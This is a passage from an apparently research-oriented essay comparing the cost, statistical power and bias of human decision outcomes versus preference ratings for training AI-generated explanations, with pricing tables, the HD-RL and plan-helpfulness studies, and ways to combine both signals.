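The success with accuracy is less impressive because the policy's inputs included whether the AI was right, and it often withheld help altogether when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this input is unrealistic, since a real system can only estimate its own reliability. The accuracy policy also had γ set to 0, so it didn't assign any credit over time.

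The weak results for learning don't rule out assigning such credit. In the larger test, each policy had about 80 people in each group, and each person answered nine questions afterwards. A comparison of that size would probably miss a gain of less than 7 or 8 points. People also had help on 15 questions in that test instead of 21, so they had less opportunity to learn. In the tutoring data described earlier, effects on later outcomes were also much weaker.

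One result suggests that immediate and later benefits can conflict. In the larger test, people with low need for cognition learned more when they always got an explanation alone than when a recommendation came with it, but they made more mistakes during the task when the AI was wrong. A reward based only on the current decision would reflect those mistakes but not the learning.

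## What decisions cost compared with preference ratings

On a short task, one decision costs about as much as one preference rating. Preferences are still much cheaper for comparing explanations, because one rater can compare several explanations of the same case, nobody has to know the right answer, and people's preferences often differ more clearly between explanations than their accuracy does.

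### The price of one label

Most of the cost of a decision is paying people to read. According to *What is your pricing?* by Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, Prolific recommends paying people at least $12 an hour and charges companies a further 42.857%, for a total of $17.14 an hour. A 130-word post and an 80-word list of cues take about 53 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so a decision takes roughly a minute. If each person spends three minutes on instructions and then makes 12 decisions, the instructions add 15 seconds per decision. A bonus of 5 cents for each correct answer, to encourage effort, adds about 4 cents on average, including Prolific's fee. The total is about 40 cents per decision.

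A preference rater reads the same post and two lists, which takes 20 seconds longer. No rating is correct or incorrect, so there is no bonus, and the total is about 45 cents.

An expert task might ask lawyers to read the file of an employment dispute and decide whether the court upheld a clause that stopped someone from joining a competitor. Suppose the file takes ten minutes to read and each explanation takes two. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the rates that platforms advertise for training AI. On 4 December 2026, the median for law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour on the lowest-paying platform to $300 on the highest. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports advertisements offering attorneys $400 an hour. At $300 an hour, before any platform fee, a decision with one explanation costs $60 and a preference between two explanations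 costs $70.

| | Forum post | Legal file |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and fees per hour | $17.14 | $300 |
| One decision | $0.40 | $60 |
| One preference between two explanations | $0.45 | $70 |
| One preference when the rater ranks four explanations | $0.11 | $15 |

Preferences become cheap in the last row because someone who ranks four explanations gives six comparisons after reading the case once. OpenTrain's *How to scope an RLHF data program* recommends this approach and notes that OpenAI had people rank four to nine outputs per prompt for InstructGPT, an early model trained on preferences. Ranking nine outputs gives 36 comparisons, though these are worth less than 36 comparisons from different people because they all reflect one person's taste. Decisions don't allow this saving, because a lawyer who has decided on a file can't decide on it afresh with another explanation. Four decisions on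 one file therefore require four lawyers and cost $240, compared with $90 for one lawyer's ranking.

Scoring decisions also requires a correct answer for each case. In the legal example, the court's ruling supplies it at almost no cost. If there were no ruling and three more lawyers had to study each file, each file would cost $150 more. With only two decisions per file, one for each policy, the cost per decision would rise from $60 to $135. Expensive correct answers therefore weaken the case for spreading decisions over many files, which we recommended earlier for statistical reasons.

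A developer who wants to know whether explanations help at all also needs a control group that decides without them. If the control group is the same size as each of the other two groups, it adds half to the cost of comparing two policies. Preference ratings have no equivalent control and can't show whether explanations help, because people can prefer one useless explanation to another.

Companies often pay more for preferences than the 45 cents calculated above. Lambert puts the price of one human preference in 2026 at about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. Part of the difference comes from using more skilled raters. Mercor's job advertisement *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers people with a good degree and some experience $50 to $60 an hour to write research questions and evaluation materials. At $55 an hour, the 95 seconds in the example above would cost $1.45. Real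 prompts and answers are also often longer than a forum post and a list of cues.

Buying preference ratings takes organisation as well as money. Lambert describes a smaller contract that costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Developers often throw out much of the first batches while they work out with the vendor what they want. The ratings should also compare outputs from the model in training or a closely related one, so they lose value as the model changes. Decisions lose value in the same way, and if a developer's training schedule is fast, four months of volunteers' decisions could be out of date before they have all been collected.

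### What people preferred in the HD-RL study

Shu and colleagues collected both kinds of data, which allows an unusually direct comparison. For the policy trained on preferences, 1,819 people made 18,891 comparisons between two lists of cues for the same post. The researchers used these to train a *Bradley–Terry* reward model, which gives each list a score *s* and assumes that

P(list A is preferred to list B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*_A − *s*_B))).

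Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead means a 73% chance. The reward model otherwise had the same design as the decision simulator, and the researchers trained the policy with the same algorithm.

The training met its own goal of producing lists that people prefer. In 550 further comparisons, 85 people chose between the new policy's lists and lists by the commercial models. They preferred the new policy's lists 62.2% of the time, with a margin of error of about 4 points, so the reward model had learned some of what people like.

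People's preferences had little to do with whether a list pointed to the right answer. Shu and colleagues looked at pairs of lists for AI-written posts in which one list suggested an AI author and the other a human. People chose the list suggesting an AI 50.8% of the time, yet in the decision data, such lists made people 28 points more accurate on these posts.

This near-indifference is less surprising given how badly people do the task. Those who saw only the text recognised about 45% of AI posts. People who can't tell whether an AI wrote a post can't tell which list of cues points to the right answer, so their comparison of the two lists can't provide that information, however many people are asked.

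People did prefer the longer list when it was more than 50 words longer than the other, choosing it 58.7% of the time. With smaller differences, they chose the longer list between 49.7% and 52.7% of the time.

On the Bradley–Terry scale, a 50.8% preference is a lead of 0.03 points and a 58.7% preference is a lead of 0.35. A reward model that fitted these averages would give about eleven times as much reward for more than 50 extra words as for pointing to the right author. Raters may prefer long lists partly for other qualities that long lists tend to have, but a policy can learn to write more either way.

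### The price of a conclusion

Showing that people prefer the new lists takes far fewer labels than showing that the lists help them decide correctly. A study needs about 130 comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 62.2% preference from 50%. People were right 51.3% of the time with the commercial models' lists and 54.0% of the time with the preference-trained policy's lists. To have the same chance of detecting that difference, a study needs about 5,400 decisions per group, or 10,700 in all, which is 82 times the number of comparisons.

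Individual ratings are almost as noisy as decisions. A choice that goes one way 62.2% of the time has a variance of 0.235, compared with about 0.25 for a decision at these levels of accuracy. OpenTrain cites a finding from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, that people reach only 60–70% accuracy on some preference datasets, so disagreement between raters can come from the task itself rather than careless work.

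The factor of 82 is the product of two smaller factors. The preference is 12.2 points from 50%, while the gain in accuracy is only 2.7 points, and the square of that ratio is about 20. The other factor is 4, because a preference study compares one measured share with a known 50%, while a decision study has to measure two accuracies, which doubles the variance of the difference and requires two groups.

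The table applies the prices above, assuming independent labels. The last two rows use the earlier sample sizes for a baseline of 55%.

| Conclusion | Labels needed | Cost with forum posts | Cost with legal files |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer one policy 62.2% of the time | 130 comparisons | $60 | $9,100 |
| Accuracy rises from 51.3% to 54.0% | 10,700 decisions | $4,300 | $640,000 |
| Accuracy rises by 5 points | 3,060 decisions | $1,200 | $180,000 |
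| Accuracy rises by 10 points | 740 decisions | $300 | $44,000 |

Lawyers might start above 55% accuracy, which would somewhat reduce the numbers in the last column. Even so, a developer can easily afford to test for a 5-point gain with forum posts, while the same test with expensive experts is a major research project.

The gain of 2.7 points may not be real. The 51.3% comes from the 2,712 posts behind the simulator and the 54.0% from the 678 posts in the final test, so one set may have been easier. On the same 678 posts, people were right 51.2% of the time with the untrained model's lists, a difference of 2.8 points. But those two conditions had only 821 and 1,010 decisions, and the difference has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on preferences helped people decide.

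At the crowd prices above, 18,891 preferences and 21,263 decisions for training would each have cost about $8,500. On this task, the policy trained on human decisions led to about 10 points more accuracy than the one trained on human preferences. The preference-trained policy also did no better than one trained on decisions simulated by a language model. Lambert puts the price of one piece of AI feedback at less than a cent, so 21,263 simulated decisions would cost at most about $200.

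### How many decisions a preference score is worth

Preference ratings have less effective noise than decisions but may be more biased, and collecting more ratings doesn't remove bias. A single number, ρ, can express the trade-off. It is the correlation between explanations' preference scores and their true recipient accuracy when each score is based on enough ratings to eliminate noise. Preferences rank explanations perfectly by accuracy if ρ is 1 and are useless for ranking them this way if ρ is 0.

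Assume, as in the earlier example, that true accuracy varies between explanations with a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation between an explanation's average over *n* decisions and its true accuracy is the square root of the reliability calculated there. Decisions therefore rank explanations better than unlimited preferences when that reliability is greater than ρ²:

0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.24/*n*) > ρ².

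Solving for *n* gives

*n* > (0.24 / 0.0025) × ρ² / (1 − ρ²) = 96ρ² / (1 − ρ²).

The correlation ρ also determines how much accuracy a developer gains by choosing the explanation with the highest preference score. If scores and accuracies follow bell curves, the best of eight explanations is on average 7.1 points more accurate than a typical one, and choosing by preference score gives a fraction ρ of that gain.

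| ρ | Gain from choosing the most preferred of eight | Decisions per explanation needed to beat preferences | The same, if accuracy varies by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 points | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 points | 32 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 5.7 points | 171 | 43 |

The formula also converts a preference score into an equivalent number of decisions. A perfectly measured score with a correlation of 0.5 carries as much information about an explanation as 32 decisions, which cost $12.80 at the crowd price. With a correlation of 0.2, it carries as much as four decisions, which cost $1.60. Real scores carry less information because they also contain noise. If noise makes up half the variance in the scores, a correlation of 0.5 drops to 0.35, and the score carries as much information as 14 decisions.

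A reward model or a decision simulator can score thousands of explanations for almost nothing, while collecting even four decisions on each is expensive. In the earlier example, where true accuracy varied by 6 points and the simulator's errors by 5, the simulator's scores correlated at 0.77 with true accuracy. By that measure, training against the simulator is better than training against the reward model unless preferences predict very well which explanations help.

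### How well preferences predict what helps

The best evidence on ρ comes from *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025), a study of step-by-step plans written by language models. (This is Matthew Shu, not the Dong Shu who led the HD-RL study.) In the study, 126 people solved 300 maths and trivia questions, each of which had two plans. People first picked the plan they expected to help more, then followed one chosen at random, with a calculator or a web search tool and a limit of 180 seconds. The researchers collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to follow a plan. They combined accuracy and speed into a measure of each plan's helpfulness, using an item response model to allow for differences in skill.

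The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52.0% of the maths questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, barely better than chance. People did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had chosen, so they were not just picking plans that suited them personally.

If two measures follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ, they rank a random pair the same way with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, so the average of the two results, 53.8%, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12. The true correlation is probably higher, because the measure of helpfulness was based on only about seven attempts per plan and was therefore noisy. If half of that measure's variance was noise, the correlation rises to 0.17, and unlimited preferences would be worth about three decisions per explanation. The sampling error is large with only 300 questions, and the data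 are also consistent with a correlation of about 0.4, which would make unlimited preferences worth 20 decisions per explanation.

Balepur and colleagues examined all 129 cases in which most people preferred the less helpful plan. Some plans had flaws that appeared only when somebody used them. For a question about which country the Auckland Aces' sport came from, people preferred a plan with a single search, but one person who tried it got an irrelevant page from the search tool. The other plan split the search in two, and everyone who used it succeeded. In other cases, people chose familiar methods. For a basketball problem, most preferred to add up all the points before dividing by the number of games. Of the people who used that plan, 30% got the right answer, compared with 100% for a plan that worked out each game's points first.

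People in this study preferred shorter plans, whereas those in the HD-RL study preferred much longer lists, so a developer can't correct preferences for length with a rule taken from another task. Existing reward models trained on preferences didn't solve the problem either. Six highly rated ones identified the more helpful plan between 51% and 60% of the time, depending on the model and the type of question.

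Plans are different from explanations, and other studies suggest that the correlation varies widely. In the studies described at the start, people sometimes disliked the designs that helped them most and sometimes gave the most helpful explanations the best ratings. Ma and colleagues found both patterns in a single experiment. They tested ways of bringing people's confidence into line with their accuracy, and two of them worked. One asked people to argue against their own answer, which they found more demanding and less satisfying than having no aid. The other told people how well their confidence had matched their results, and they did not show the same dislike for it.

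All this makes a low ρ plausible when readers can't check whether an explanation is right, as with AI-written posts. It should be higher when a good explanation lets readers verify the answer themselves, but a developer can't assume either without collecting some decisions.

Agreement between raters can't replace that check, because people who all like long lists will agree with one another. Methods that clean preference data can fail for a similar reason. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) trained simulated robots to move, using comparisons by artificial raters that sometimes made mistakes. When the mistakes depended on features of the movements being compared, a leading method for filtering out errors often did worse than methods with no filter. In one task, though, the filter handled mistakes linked to large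 forces better than purely random ones. Still, a filter that looks for random mistakes is unlikely to remove a taste that most raters share.

### Where preferences are the better choice

Many tasks have no correct decision to reward. Lambert's *Lecture 8* gives the examples of which poem is better, which explanation is clearer and which tone is kinder. If clarity or kindness is the goal, a preference measures it fairly directly, and the argument about correlation with accuracy doesn't apply. Someone choosing a career or a charity may also want help thinking, though nobody else can say afterwards which choice was correct.

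Preference ratings also work when a correct answer exists but no current model can produce it. As Lambert points out, people can often recognise the better of two answers long before they could write a good one, and a model can learn from a comparison even if both answers are wrong. When the reward comes from decisions, a case that everybody gets wrong under every explanation provides no training signal for the policy.

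Even where decisions matter most, people have to be willing to read an explanation. Paid participants and volunteers on a research site read what they are given, but a busy moderator may close a tedious list of cues and guess. An experiment that makes everyone read the explanations would not show this problem. Balepur and colleagues warn that training on helpfulness alone could become paternalistic, and they suggest adapting helpful outputs to people's tastes. When two explanations help equally, it makes sense to use the one people like.

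Preferences can serve as a first filter when even a few decisions are too expensive. At the legal prices above, a well-measured preference score is worth four decisions, or $240, even with a correlation of only 0.2. Ranking four explanations of a file costs $90 per lawyer, so a few such rankings could be worth the money unless the correlation is close to zero.

### Combining preferences with decisions

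The simplest combination is to train on preferences and test the finished policy with decisions. With 12 decisions per person and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, detecting a 5-point gap between the new policy and the old one takes about 4,800 decisions. At crowd prices this costs about $1,900, less than half a percent of the $500,000 preference contract that Lambert describes. A developer who spends that much on preferences would find it hard to justify not testing whether the result helps people. With lawyers at $60 per decision, the same test would cost $288,000, so a developer might have to settle for detecting a 10-point gap, which would cost about $70,000.

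A final test can reveal that preference training failed, but it can't repair the policy. To do that, the developer needs to collect decisions earlier and learn which of the features people like also help them. This can be inexpensive if the developer already suspects a specific feature. For example, a language model can sort lists of cues by whether they suggest an AI or a person, as GPT-5.4 did for Shu and colleagues. If the direction of a list changes accuracy on AI posts by 28 points, fewer than 100 decisions spread over many such posts can detect the effect, at a cost of about $40. The developer could then add a reward for pointing to the correct answer, which the preference data had failed to provide, or correct the reward model's bias toward length in the same way. Detecting the effects of subtler features takes thousands of decisions, as in the factorial experiments described earlier.

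Preference scores can also be combined with decisions on the same explanations. If their errors are unrelated, their information adds up, so a preference score as informative as 32 decisions, combined with 32 real decisions, is as informative as 64 decisions. However, preference scores add little to the final comparison of two policies. Even if they have a correlation of 0.5 with true accuracy, their correlation with a single decision is only about 0.05, because the outcome of a single decision is almost entirely chance. Using them as a covariate would therefore reduce the number of decisions needed by about 0.3%.

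Another option is to send only selected cases to the more expensive kind of judge. Lambert describes research in which people label the hardest examples and an AI labels the rest, and Balepur and colleagues suggest reserving real outcomes for selected cases. For explanations, good cases to select are those where a preference model and a decision simulator rank the same lists differently. If the two models agree, collecting more decisions would seldom change the training. The developer should still test some randomly chosen cases, because both models can make the same mistake.

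The study of plans also suggests that ρ could be measured cheaply by collecting both labels from the same person. In that study, people compared the two plans before following one of them, and the researchers report that the comparison had little effect on how well people followed the plan. With lists of cues, seeing the rival list could easily influence the decision, so it would be safer to show it only afterwards. The person would read one list, decide, then see the other list and say which is better, all before learning the answer. At crowd prices, the second list adds about 10 to 15 cents to a 40-cent decision. After a few thousand such trials, the developer would know whether the features people prefer are also the ones that help.

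Using volunteers removes most of the cost of a decision. The 2,452 people who supplied HD-RL's training data saved Shu and colleagues about $8,500 at the rates above. But collecting the data took four months, at fewer than 180 decisions a day, and the researchers had no control over who took part or when people stopped. People will also spot AI-written posts for fun, whereas few lawyers will read employment disputes unpaid, so volunteers are hardest to find for the most expensive decisions.

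Products already in use could supply decisions at almost no extra cost. A moderation tool could show its users different explanations at random and record which of their decisions other moderators overturned on appeal. Companies already ask for preferences during ordinary use, and the Facebook study showed that clicks can serve as an outcome on a very large scale. The data would come from the tool's intended users doing their real work.

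The people who generate the most data may not be typical. tianpan.co (2026) warns that heavy users with particular habits dominate the signals a product logs, and recommends giving weight to the variety of prompts rather than the volume from each user. Randomly assigning explanations makes the comparison fair for the people in the data, but doesn't make those people representative.

Missing outcomes can do more damage. A hospital learns whether a biopsy was justified only if a doctor orders it. If patients who are sent home never enter the data, nobody records the mistakes caused by an explanation that leads doctors to skip necessary biopsies. Training on those records would reward the explanation for preventing doubtful biopsies but never penalise it for missed cancers. To avoid this, the hospital would have to follow up at least a random sample of the patients sent home, and so pay for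 correct answers after all.
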